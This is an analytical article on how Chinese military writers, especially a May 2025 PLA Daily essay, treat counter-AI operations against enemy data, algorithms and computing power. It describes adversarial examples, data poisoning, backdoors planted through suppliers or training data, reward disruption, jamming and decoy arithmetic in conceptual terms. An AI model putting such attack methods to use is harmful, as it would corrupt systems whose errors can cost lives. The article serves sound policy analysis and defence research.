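# Chinese military writing on adversarial vulnerability in intelligentized warfare

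## Intelligentized warfare and how AI systems can be attacked

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) term for war in which artificial intelligence is used throughout sensing, command, weapons and logistics. The PLA is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, whose leaders have made intelligentized warfare a goal of military modernization since 2017. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) estimates that Chinese writers have produced thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles on future warfare. Most of these writers expect AI to add to military power. Some also discuss adversarial vulnerability, which is an AI system's susceptibility to failures that an opponent causes on purpose. They see it as an opportunity in enemy systems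 and a danger in China's own.

### Three stages of modernization

The PLA divides its modernization into three overlapping stages, which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organization RAND. Mechanization (机械化) means acquiring enough modern weapons, of high enough quality, to match other major militaries. Informatization (信息化) means using information technology to connect those weapons and collect data from them. Intelligentization (智能化) follows once the connected weapons produce vast amounts of data, and means using AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Each stage builds on the one before and inherits its weaknesses. For example, an AI system that gets its data over a network is of little use when the network goes down.

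*The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, traces how the sequence took shape in official statements over about thirteen years. In August 2007 Hu Jintao, then the Party's general secretary, told the PLA to take mechanization as its base and informatization as its guide. His successor Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at the 19th Party Congress in October 2017. Bresnick notes that Xi also set 2020 as the date for basic mechanization in that speech. The government's defence white paper of July 2019 stated that war was moving faster towards its informatized form and that intelligentized warfare was only starting to appear. In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and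 intelligentization, with 2027, the PLA's centenary, as the target year. A month later a Defence Ministry spokesman said that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and had made major progress on informatization.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists broader targets for later years, with military modernization basically complete by 2035 and "world-class forces" by 2049.

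In March 2026 a military spokesman named intelligentization, the third stage, for the first time among the priorities of China's defence spending. In Guo (2026), *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, the military commentator Zhang Junshe explained the change and said that work on intelligentization had only just begun. The same month, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. The plan gives priority to the PLA's transition to intelligentized warfare, according to Nishanth P (2026), *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*. Because this work is so new, much of what Chinese authors write about intelligentized combat is forecast.

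### Why AI looks like a chance to catch up

In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi headed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the PLA. He called intelligentization a rare opportunity to "overtake on the curve", as one car passes another on a bend. Chai and Hsieh explain that in mature fields such as mechanical engineering, electronics and systems integration, a latecomer who follows the leader's route stays behind because the leader keeps advancing. Military AI is at an early stage, so China can start nearly level with everyone else. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reports the same hope of "leapfrog development" among Chinese theorists. *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* (Kania, 2021) describes an ambition to overtake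 the American military as well as equal it.

Chai and Hsieh add a more practical motive for adopting AI. The PLA operates old and new equipment side by side, and its mechanized and informatized systems do not work together easily. AI might help to connect them, and might help commanders who receive more data than they can read.

Many of the Chinese experts whom Bresnick read worry that the PLA still trails the United States in fielding AI. Chai and Hsieh do not expect China to reverse that position in the short term, partly because of American technology controls. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, quoted in Deseret News (2026), limited access to high-performance AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large models, still constrained China's AI sector in 2024.

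AI that performs well in a trial gives no advantage in war unless it keeps working while an opponent tries to break it. This is also true of American AI, so a military that sees itself as weaker than the United States has reason to study attacks on AI as well as AI itself.

### Where an attack can enter

Most current military AI relies on trained models. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which engineers adjust by running examples through it until its outputs match the right answers. In use, it takes new input and computes an output such as "tank", "civilian lorry" or "most likely route". It is not guaranteed to give a sensible answer when the input is unlike the training examples. An opponent can exploit this weakness, or interrupt the process, at five points.

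The sensor input is the most exposed, since anyone within view of a camera or radar can influence what it records. Decoys, camouflage and false signals long predate AI, but AI makes a new kind of deception possible. This is the adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model misclassifies it. An attacker can look for tiny changes to an image's many thousands of pixel values that each lower the model's score for "tank", and the effects of these changes add up. A pattern painted on a tank's roof might cause a drone's recognition model to label the tank a lorry, while a person looking at the same image would still recognize a tank.

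Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns so that it learns something false. Suppose a navy trains a ship classifier on radio and radar emissions that it collects in peacetime. An opponent who knows this could have its frigates imitate merchant ships for months. The classifier would then learn to identify those frigates as merchant ships, and would misidentify them when war began. The opponent would need patience and some knowledge of how the navy gathers data, but no access to the navy's computers.

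An opponent who gains access to the model, perhaps through a supplier, can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an aircraft-recognition model might pass every acceptance test and still classify any aircraft with a certain wing marking as friendly. An opponent can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An attacker who steals a copy of the model can take their time searching for inputs that make it fail, then bring only the successful ones to the battlefield.

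Communication links carry data to the model and orders away from it. An attacker can jam a link by drowning its signal in noise, or spoof it by substituting a false signal. If jamming cuts a drone swarm off from its command vehicle, each drone has to continue with only its own sensors and processor, or turn back. Spoofing can be worse for the victim because the swarm keeps operating on a false position or order.

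The last target is the computing hardware, which includes processors, servers, and the power and cooling they need. An attacker can exhaust or destroy it. Several hundred cheap decoys might give an air-defence system so many tracks to process that it identifies the one real missile too late. A strike on the data centre would achieve more, but would be harder to deny. Military writers call the first kind of attack a soft kill, which disables a system by interference or deception, and the second a hard kill, which destroys it physically. Chinese authors call the whole field counter-AI operations (反人工智能作战) and usually sort the targets into data, algorithms and computing power.

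### Speed and the human position

Two models of combat explain why these attacks matter so much to the PLA. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is the decision cycle that each side tries to complete first. The kill chain is narrower and covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors writing since 2024 concentrate on using AI to make kill chains faster, larger in scale and cheaper. One of them, Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District, has written of "instant kills" by intelligent combat systems that shorten the OODA loop. Speed is also central to Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which the U.S. Department of Defense identifies as the PLA's core operational concept. Under this concept, networked forces use big data and AI to find weak points in the American military system and exploit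 them quickly.

Every step in such a chain depends on parts of the system that an attacker can target. False sensor input corrupts observation. A poisoned or backdoored model corrupts orientation, the step at which raw data becomes a picture of the situation. Overloaded processors delay the decision, and a jammed link may stop the action even when every earlier step worked. An early error can also pass through the whole chain, and a faster chain leaves less time to catch it.

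Whether anyone catches a system's mistake depends partly on the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. A human on the loop supervises and can stop the system. With humans out of the loop, nobody is involved once the system starts. Suppose an officer needs twenty seconds to check and approve a shot, and thirty drones arrive within two minutes. An officer in the loop can approve six shots in that time. With the officer on the loop, the system could fire at all thirty drones, but a mistake caused by a decoy leads to a shot unless the officer notices in time.

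In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Iida (2022) reports that participants in the PLA debate expect AI and officers to share command and complement each other in making decisions. A 2019 essay in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, went further, according to Chai and Hsieh's summary: people end up behind the front as "designers" who store their operational thinking in the weapons beforehand, as algorithms and data.

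### How much authority a Chinese text carries

Chai and Hsieh introduce that last idea with the words "the PLA believes", but they cite only the single signed essay. Foreign writing on the subject often attributes one author's view to the whole PLA, partly because the documents that would establish what the PLA believes are hard or impossible for outsiders to read.

The highest of these are the military strategic guidelines, in which the Central Military Commission sets out the threats the armed forces should prepare for and the principles for using force. The U.S. Department of Defense says the guidelines are not public, and it repeatedly qualifies its account of the latest revision with "probably" and "likely". Doctrine in the strict sense is a set of authoritative regulations for operations and training. Its capstone is the *Joint Operations Outline (Trial)*, which the PLA issued in November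 2020.

Leaders' speeches, Party resolutions and white papers are the most authoritative public texts. They set direction and dates but rarely explain how a weapon or method works. CSET researchers have warned that such high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and that sceptics may dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

Teaching texts from PLA academies rank next. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) argues that one of them, the National Defense University's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, marks a "decisive doctrinal turn" because it presents intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. That is probably an overstatement. The book is good evidence of what a leading PLA institution teaches, but it does not bind commanders as a regulation would.

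Signed essays in PLA Daily carry less authority than the teaching texts. Wang and colleagues point out that the newspaper is a main channel of communication to the whole force. Its contributors range from members of an air-defence brigade to researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences. Publication there shows that an idea is acceptable, but not that the PLA has adopted it. Foreign readers sometimes miss this distinction. The Washington Times (2026), for example, described an essay on future air warfare as an internal military report, although PLA Daily had printed it. The same article quotes the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a U.S. Air Force think tank, which credited the essay with "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", a fair description as long as orthodoxy is not taken to mean an order.

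Journal articles by PLA officers and defence-industry engineers have even less official standing, and work by civilian academics has the least. But an engineer's explanation in a specialist journal of why a recognition model fails may be better evidence on that point than a Party resolution. Bresnick considers deliberate misrepresentation unlikely in such journals because the authors write mainly for other Chinese experts. He also cautions that civilians may know little about secret systems, and that even PLA authors may not know about the latest work or be allowed to discuss it.

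No official text has filled the gap between these layers. Bassler and Noon wrote in September 2021 that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. In June 2024 Bresnick reported that it had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that its definitions remained "purposefully vague". The closest thing to a change since then is the PLA's Regulations on Military Theory Work, which took effect on 1 March 2026. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) explains that the regulations require research into the "winning mechanisms" of informatized and intelligentized warfare. This is an instruction to develop theory, and the PLA has not released the full text. No published guidance on the concepts themselves has come to light since Bresnick wrote, though some may exist. Foreign analysts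 thus mostly infer what they call Chinese doctrine on AI from unofficial writing.

Politics shapes the Chinese military writing that foreign readers see. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, and state censors can remove whole publications. Bresnick therefore reads a recommendation that the PLA build some capability as an indirect admission that it needs to make progress there. This method is reasonable but imprecise, since an author may recommend something merely because it is fashionable. Some writers also exaggerate. In articles that Tang cites, PLA Daily itself has criticized military theorists for setting their own agendas and inflating their results. It is probably less risky for an officer to describe how to deceive American systems than how the PLA's own could fail, so a frank passage about Chinese weaknesses deserves more weight than a confident one about Chinese strengths.

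## How counter-AI operations entered Chinese military writing

### War as a clash of systems

Chinese authors who write about attacking enemy AI build on a theory of war that predates their interest in AI, called systems confrontation (体系对抗). In this theory, modern armed forces win or lose as whole systems of sensors, command posts, communications, weapons and supply, and whether the system holds together matters more than the quality of any single weapon. Each side tries to break the links and nodes the other depends on. For example, an air force with two hundred fighters and four radar aircraft might suffer more from losing the four radar aircraft than from losing twenty fighters, because the surviving pilots could no longer see far enough to fight together.

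The theory suits a military that cannot match the United States weapon for weapon. The American "revolution in military affairs", the combination of precision weapons with information networks, has deeply influenced the PLA since the 1990s, according to Wang Peng-cheng's *中共人工智慧運用於國防戰力對我防衛作戰影響之研究*, a Taiwanese study of the PLA's use of AI. The PLA responded by looking for American weaknesses it could exploit at a suitable moment.

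Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021) wrote in *矛与盾的角力与争锋* ("The contest of spear and shield"), a PLA Daily essay on unmanned weapons, that war had fully entered the age of systems confrontation. One of their examples is Israel's 1982 attack on Syrian air defences in the Bekaa Valley. By their account, Israeli forces first located and marked the missile sites, then flew drones that tricked the crews into switching on their radars, and fired missiles that home in on radar emissions. They destroyed more than ten sites in a short time. The launchers depended on the radars, and a cheap decoy was enough to make the crews reveal the radars' locations.

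An officer who thinks this way will ask what any new American capability depends on. An AI system depends, among other things, on parts that earlier target lists did not include, such as a model's training data.

### The algorithm game

By early 2019 PLA theorists were discussing an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), alongside intelligent operations and intelligentized warfare. Eastwood (2019) reported in *A Smarter Battlefield?*, an article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, that they hoped these ideas would improve soldiers' situational awareness and reduce the fog of war. The word 博弈 means a contest of moves and countermoves, as in chess, and also appears in the Chinese name for game theory. In an algorithm game, each side's best move depends on what the other side's algorithm will do.

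Suppose an air-defence algorithm always assigns its interceptors to whatever threatens the most valuable target. An opponent who watches it through several raids can work out the rule, send cheap drones towards a headquarters, and aim the real missiles at a fuel depot. The defender can make the algorithm less predictable, but that also makes it somewhat less efficient. Each side therefore has reason to study the enemy's algorithm and hide its own, even if neither can access the other's computers.

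Later PLA commentary turned this into advice. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, an article for the American news site Defense One, Singer and Graham (2025) describe analysts who urge planners to probe how enemy algorithms make decisions and to manoeuvre in ways that do not fit the patterns those algorithms learned. The analysts also recommend scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms, which is conventional electronic warfare.

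Contributors to PLA Daily had meanwhile been writing about AI's strengths and weaknesses separately. An essay in PLA Daily (February 2020) urged the PLA to build advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. It argued that informatized war had a "human in the loop", while intelligentized war would have "data in the loop", so the two sides would compete first for control of data. Three months later, an essay on AI's military risks in PLA Daily (May 2020) warned that breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when someone poisons the data. A reader of both essays could conclude that an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power were worth attacking, and that at least its data was open to attack.

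The emphasis on speed made algorithms seem even more important. A May 2021 essay in PLA Daily put the length of the OODA loop at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, nineteen minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. These figures depend heavily on which strikes are counted and do not form a measured trend, but they explain why the essay presents abilities derived from data, models and algorithms as the ultimate contest of human intelligence. If commanders have only seconds to act, the machine's output largely decides what happens, so an opponent gains more by corrupting it.

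The algorithm game has also led some of the PLA's likely opponents to consider attacking Chinese AI. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in the Taiwanese navy's journal, Chang Chih-wei describes PLA wargaming as moving to a "data-driven" form built around the algorithm game. He writes that Chinese decision systems such as Zhanlu (戰顱) and Xianzhi (先知, "prophet") can fill gaps in the battlefield picture well enough to defeat the concealment Taiwan relies on to preserve its forces. He recommends that Taiwan's navy respond with data pollution and tactical lures, which is very close to what PLA authors propose against the United States. Chang is arguing for a programme, so he has some reason to make the Chinese systems sound capable.

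### From counter-drone to counter-AI

Yang and Gao's essay of July 2021 is mainly about how to fight with and against unmanned machines. They treat unmanned and counter-unmanned operations (反无人作战) as a spear and a shield that develop in response to each other. They give the attacker the advantage in cost, putting an American Predator drone at about $3 million and an F-22 fighter at about $123 million, and point out that the fighter also carries a pilot. The defender often cannot tell where a drone is coming from or its purpose, and has to mobilize radars, interceptors and electronic warfare units to stop it.

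The defender has more tools to choose from. Yang and Gao list conventional air defence, lasers, high-power microwaves and jamming, and recommend combining soft and hard kill. They also cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone in December 2011, which they attribute to electronic deception, as Iran did. Outsiders never confirmed that explanation. Yang and Gao apply systems confrontation to drone swarms, calling for weapons that hit mother ships, platforms and nodes to "break the swarm, destroy the network and cut the links" (破群、毁网、断链).

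At this stage the target is still the machine and its connections. Yang and Gao say defenders should acquire automatic target recognition, but they do not propose feeding false images to an enemy's recognition model or corrupting its training data. However, they expect unmanned weapons to sense, decide and coordinate increasingly on their own. As these weapons rely less on communications links, jamming those links achieves less, and an attacker has more reason to target the software that replaced the remote pilot.

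Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (2024), of the Southwest Institute of Technology and Engineering in Chongqing, come closer to treating intelligence itself as the thing in dispute. Their paper in the defence-technology journal 国防科技, *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare*, analyses "intelligent attack" (智攻) and "intelligent defence" (智防) as a pair and looks for the balance between them, much as Yang and Gao had done for drones. It also considers how machine intelligence relates to human work. They conclude from confrontation scenarios, combat equipment and new technologies that China should speed up building both intelligent forces and a combined system of intelligent attack and defence.

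Their article is evidence that defence engineers were interested in the problem. It is weak evidence of PLA plans, since an institute of this kind may benefit from the development programme it recommends.

Other technical work from 2024 was more specific. Singer and Graham cite a study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among soft-kill methods. In October, the *Journal of Information Engineering University* published a framework by Chang Heyu and colleagues for "artificial intelligence security confrontation" in cyberspace. Wang and colleagues count it among the PLA's studies of fighting an opponent who also has AI. Specialists therefore had terms for attacks on models before the subject reached PLA Daily's general readers in its present form.

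### The essay of 20 May 2025

On 20 May 2025 PLA Daily printed *关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战* ("Pay attention to counter-AI operations in intelligentized warfare"), by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. Wang and colleagues identify both as professors at the PLA Army Engineering University. The term in the title, 反人工智能作战, has the same construction as Yang and Gao's term for counter-unmanned operations, with "artificial intelligence" in place of "unmanned". Singer and Graham translate it as "counter-AI warfare", and Wang and colleagues as "anti-artificial intelligence operations". "Operations" is the better translation of 作战 because the Chinese term covers a type of action within a war, while "warfare" suggests a separate form of war.

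In the fullest English account, Singer and Graham describe counter-AI operations as operations that treat the enemy's AI as a set of targets and assign forces to each part. There are three targets:

- **Data.** Forces inject junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data, and change how their own vehicles appear to sensors. Coatings and emitters can make one vehicle resemble another on radar, in infrared and in visible light, and forces can even imitate its engine vibration.
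- **Algorithms.** Forces exploit weaknesses in the model with logical tricks and specially made inputs. They may also disrupt its "reward", the score by which a learning system judges its own success, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches.
- **Computing power.** Hard-kill attacks strike data centres and links physically or through cyberspace. Soft-kill attacks fill the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's limited processors have too much to deal with.

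These are the same three items that the February 2020 essay said the PLA should build up. Chinese engineers, like engineers elsewhere, commonly name them as the ingredients of AI, which makes the scheme easy to teach and remember. It fits actual attacks less neatly. Poisoning training data to plant a backdoor is an attack on both the data and the algorithm. Singer and Graham's account places strikes on links under computing power, but a cut link also deprives a model of data. The scheme also has no separate category for the officer who reads the model's output and may believe it too readily.

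Kang and Li argue that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack all three targets at once, presumably because a defender can use what is left intact to repair what is damaged. Suppose decoys fool a model that recognizes tanks. The defender can photograph the decoys and retrain the model, which takes clean data and computing power. The defender can also compare the camera image with radar and heat readings, which takes more computing power at the moment of decision. If the attacker has also contaminated the new training data and overloaded the processors, neither remedy is likely to work in time.

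A simultaneous attack would be hard to arrange. Data poisoning may need months of preparation, while a jammer can start working in seconds. The attacks can also interfere with each other. Heavy jamming may prevent an enemy radar from recording the false signature another unit has prepared for it. A missile that destroys a data centre also destroys any backdoor in the models running there. Commanders would have to decide when they want the enemy's AI to keep working and be wrong, and when they want it to stop. Singer and Graham report no discussion of these conflicts, which suggests that the scheme is not yet developed enough to be an operational plan.

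The essay also deals with defence. Wang and colleagues cite it for the concern that adversaries might attack the infrastructure behind China's own AI, such as computing centres and power plants. This concern follows from the scheme, because an army that sees foreign data centres as targets has reason to expect attacks on its own.

Foreign analysts describe the essay quite differently. Wang and colleagues discuss it in a chapter on what the PLA fears. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, apparently include the same essay among seven PLA Daily pieces that month about data in war. They report a call to develop "anti-AI warfare" strategies, because opponents such as the United States will rely heavily on AI, and to disrupt enemy algorithms and decision cycles by asymmetric means. Singer and Graham present it as a "playbook".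 All three accounts can be accurate about the content, since the essay discusses attack and defence together, but they differ on how far the PLA has got.

### Later writing

No published Chinese rebuttal of the three-target scheme is known, but some later writing makes one part of it look harder to carry out. On 24 November 2026 PLA Daily printed *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, an essay by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng on how AI changes the way armies understand a battlefield. They describe individual soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres as nodes that can each observe and judge independently. They argue that if an attack disables a command node, the others can share information and keep a basic cycle of understanding going.

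An attacker could not stop an enemy force of this kind by destroying a single control centre. A strike on its central data centre would still weaken it, especially if the force trains its models there, but drones with their own processors would keep fighting. An attacker might achieve more by corrupting the data that the nodes share, because each node could pass the error to its neighbours. However, Zhang and Meng are writing about the potential of intelligentized forces, and they do not show that such a network would survive heavy jamming, which would cut the connections it depends on.

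They also expect that future commanders, unlike earlier ones, will have too much information rather than too little. They propose using algorithms to assess the reliability and timeliness of incoming information, look for anomalies and remove redundant data. Such filters would make crude flooding with junk data less effective, but they would also give the attacker another algorithm to deceive, because a filter that learns what reliable data looks like can learn the wrong patterns.

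### Playbook or proposal

Singer and Graham write that the PLA "conceives its counter-AI playbook as a triad" and is "teaching troops to fight the model as much as the soldier". For the triad, they cite the May essay, a signed article in the PLA Daily series 智能化战争面面观, which they translate as "Intelligentized Warfare Panorama". Officers and academics use the series to try out ideas. Essays in the preceding months discussed precision strikes assigned like online orders, innovation in operational theory, and command compared with the philosophers' "brain in a vat". PLA Daily has also regularly covered China's own use of AI. From January 2024 to July 2025, it published one or two articles a month on how AI can strengthen kill chains, by Wang and colleagues' count.

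The title also counts against the playbook reading. Kang and Li ask readers to pay attention to counter-AI operations, which they would have less reason to do if units already had instructions to carry them out. Morris and colleagues likewise found a call to develop strategies. Bresnick reads recommendations as indirect admissions, and on that reading the authors think the PLA still lacks much of this capability.

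Singer and Graham's stronger evidence comes from training. They report that an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, and that decoys in an artillery exercise drew fire from an opposing force with AI-assisted targeting. These reports suggest that some units practise deception in settings where AI may be present. But the drone regiment's drill took place in August 2023, twenty-one months before the essay, so the regiment cannot have been applying the essay's ideas. Armies also trained with decoys long before AI recognition models existed. Singer and Graham also mention recent guidance on how units collect, label and track data, which feeds into training scenarios and performance scores. This guidance is closer to an institutional rule than anything in a newspaper essay, but the PLA would need it just as much if it only wanted to train its own models well.

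In March 2025, two months before Kang and Li's essay, the defence news site C4ISRNET published an opinion article, *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), that called for a doctrine of AI countermeasures. It proposed polluting large language models, exploiting the biases of enemy leaders, attacking computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons, and using Conway's Law, the observation that organizations design systems that mirror their own structure, to look for flaws. Like Kang and Li's essay, it treated data and hardware as targets. It would be a mistake to read the article as a statement of the Pentagon's plans. The same caution applies to Kang and Li's essay, even though PLA Daily, unlike C4ISRNET, is an official organ.

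In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan also worked from articles by Chinese writers, and they called their analysis preliminary. Even intelligentized warfare had no official definition when Bresnick looked in 2024, and it still has none. *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an online article from the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, treats a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel and professor at the National Defense University, as representative. Li defines intelligentized warfare as integrated war across the physical, electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, fought with intelligent weapons and matching tactics and based on an internet of things. It would be surprising if the PLA had settled doctrine for defeating enemy AI while it still relied on a professor's definition of intelligentized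 warfare.

The scheme is therefore best described as a proposal that authors at a PLA university made and PLA Daily found acceptable. It is in line with older theory and some existing training. It may have advanced beyond a proposal in classified documents, and several kinds of public evidence could show that it had.

The simplest evidence would be an entry in the *Junyu* (军语), the PLA's official glossary of military terms. In late November 2026, China Military Online was promoting an article on the new terms in a new edition, so 反人工智能作战 (counter-AI operations) is an obvious term to look for. An entry would establish what the PLA means by the term, but not whether any unit can carry out such operations. A chapter in an academy textbook, or a course organized around the three targets, would show that the PLA was teaching the scheme to officers. The Army Engineering University, where Kang and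 Li work, is a natural place for that teaching to begin.

The clearest sign that counter-AI operations had become doctrine would be a training outline or operational regulation that assigns named units to attack enemy data, algorithms or computing power and sets a standard for success. Exercise reports could provide indirect evidence if umpires recorded how often the opposing force's model misclassified vehicles and whether retraining corrected the errors. Counting only how many decoys survived would assess camouflage. Procurement notices that specify the recognition models a camouflage system must defeat would also be indirect evidence.

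A change in the PLA's strategic guideline would be weaker evidence. Chai and Hsieh think that the PLA may move from "winning informatized wars" to "winning intelligentized wars" as its AI improves. That would make the PLA more receptive to counter-AI proposals, but such a general guideline could equally support spending on China's own autonomous weapons, even without an agreed method for defeating those of other countries.

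## Deceiving sensors and corrupting data

Armies attacked enemy data long before anyone proposed the three-target scheme, since every decoy gives the enemy false data. Chinese authors propose two ways to make a recognition model give wrong answers: showing it false objects during battle and corrupting its training data beforehand. Decoys require little more than materials and some knowledge of the enemy's sensors, while poisoning takes months and requires access to the enemy's training data.

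### How a false object becomes a target

A drone searching for artillery might record an image with its camera and use software to pick out shapes that could be vehicles. A trained model then gives each shape a score for "gun". Every shape above a chosen score goes onto a target list, and an officer or another program assigns weapons. The defender on the ground has no access to this system but can control what the camera records.

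Decoys make sensors register false targets. A frame of wood and canvas may pass for a gun in a photograph taken from several kilometres up. An infrared camera would show the frame at roughly the temperature of the ground, so the builders need to put a heater where the engine would be. For radar, they can use metal plates that meet at right angles, which reflect a pulse straight back towards the transmitter. At a common radar wavelength of three centimetres, a reflector half a metre across can return as much energy as a lorry.

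Coatings can hide real vehicles from sensors or cause them to be misclassified. Radar-absorbing material turns part of the radar pulse into heat, and some paints make a hot engine cover look cooler to an infrared camera. Each coating works in a limited band of wavelengths, so a paint that hides a tank from an infrared camera may do nothing against radar.

Emitters imitate another platform. For example, a transmitter on a lorry can copy the pulse pattern of an air-defence radar, so that equipment listening for signals identifies the lorry as that radar. The engine vibration in Kang and Li's proposal is probably another form of this imitation. A running engine shakes a vehicle's hull slightly, and a sensitive radar can measure the shaking from small shifts in the frequency of the echo. A device that shakes a decoy at the right rate would reproduce those shifts.

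The defender has to know which wavelengths the enemy's sensors use, how much detail their images show and how often they observe the area. A decoy gun that has not moved or fired for three days looks suspicious. Troops can put up a single decoy quickly, but a convincing decoy battery also needs vehicle tracks, radio traffic and some visible activity, which take longer.

Knowledge of the enemy's model is useful but not essential, because a designer can practise on another model. In *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier and computed a patch that made it assign a target to a wrong class they chose. They work at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state developer of rockets and missiles, and they call research on camouflage against AI reconnaissance urgent because such reconnaissance is already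 fairly mature and widely used. Their article is good evidence that some Chinese weapons engineers now design camouflage against AI models as well as the human eye, but it does not establish that any unit uses the method.

Camouflage that distorts an enemy's measurements without hiding the target is over a century old. A May 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes the "dazzle" paint of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's heading and so to aim at it. The article proposes updating the idea for an enemy that no longer relies on human detection alone.

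Tangredi (2021), a retired U.S. Navy captain at the Naval War College, argues in *Sun Tzu Versus AI* that an AI model is very easy to fool unless it has verified information to check against. He suggests testing this by logging in to a shopping site and clicking on rackets and tennis shirts. The advertising algorithms will soon treat the user as a tennis player, even if that person has never held a racket. Only a sensor that could detect the user on a court would show whether they play. He concludes that investment in sensors matters more than investment in algorithms, and that China and Russia could deceive American forces on a scale they have not met since the Cold War.

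The experiment supports his argument less than he suggests. An advertising algorithm has little need to detect deception by customers, but a military can train its model on pictures of decoys. His point about sensors is stronger, and simple arithmetic supports it.

### The decoy arithmetic

The numbers in this example are invented. Red has 20 real guns and 80 decoys in an area. Blue's drone carries a camera and a classifier that flags 90% of real guns and 30% of decoys. It flags 18 real guns and 24 decoys. If Blue fires one missile at each, 18 of its 42 missiles, or 43%, are aimed at real guns.

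That classifier rejects 56 of the 80 decoys and misses only two guns, yet Blue wastes most of its missiles because there are four decoys for every gun. To send 90% of its missiles to real guns, Blue would have to cut the share of decoys it mistakes for guns from 30% to 2.5%. Red could undo much of that improvement by putting out more decoys.

Now Blue adds an infrared camera, which flags 90% of real guns and 20% of decoys, and fires only at targets that both sensors flag. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, Blue can multiply their rates. On average, 16.2 real guns (20 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 4.8 decoys (80 × 0.3 × 0.2) stay on the list, so 77% of missiles go to real guns. However, Blue now misses almost four real guns on average instead of two.

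Red can respond by heating its decoys. If the infrared camera then flags 80% of them, 19.2 decoys stay on the list and Blue's share of useful shots drops to 46%.

| Blue's method and Red's response | Real guns on the list | Decoys on the list | Missiles that go to real guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Camera alone, real guns under nets (60% flagged) | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Camera and infrared must agree | 16.2 | 4.8 | 77% |
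| Camera and infrared must agree, decoys heated | 16.2 | 19.2 | 46% |

The assumption that the sensors make independent mistakes favors Blue. Suppose the 24 decoys fooled the camera because Red built them best, and that they also had heaters. They would fool the infrared camera too, and the share of useful shots would be 40%, slightly worse than with the camera alone. A second sensor helps most when it measures something that Red has not thought to imitate or cannot afford to.

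Deception is a problem for China as well. The Chinese experts in Bresnick's study worry about their country's ability to develop high-end sensors and to collect and manage military data, and a force short of good sensors is easier to fool with decoys.

An army that fires within a minute of detecting a target may not have time to use a second sensor. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025), a U.S. Army captain's article on deception, describes kill chains in Ukraine so short that detection often leads to immediate engagement.

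Decoys can trick an opponent into wasting missiles even if it doesn't use AI. The Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024), citing American media, reported that Russia considered Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers a top threat and was willing to use Iskander-M ballistic missiles and long-range cruise missiles against them, so Ukraine built wooden and inflatable imitations. The same report describes an inflatable Kilo-class submarine at a Russian dockyard in Sevastopol.

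### Which Chinese drills involve AI

For the same reason, Singer and Graham's examples of Chinese practice need to be sorted into counter-AI training and ordinary drills. Any army trains with decoys. Thibault's *353 CTS blows up targets for pilots* describes how airmen at RED FLAG-Alaska, a U.S. Air Force exercise, inflate a full-size imitation of a Scud missile and its launcher for pilots to find. A drill is evidence of counter-AI training only if a model is used to help find targets, or if the troops design their decoys to exploit the way a model identifies them.

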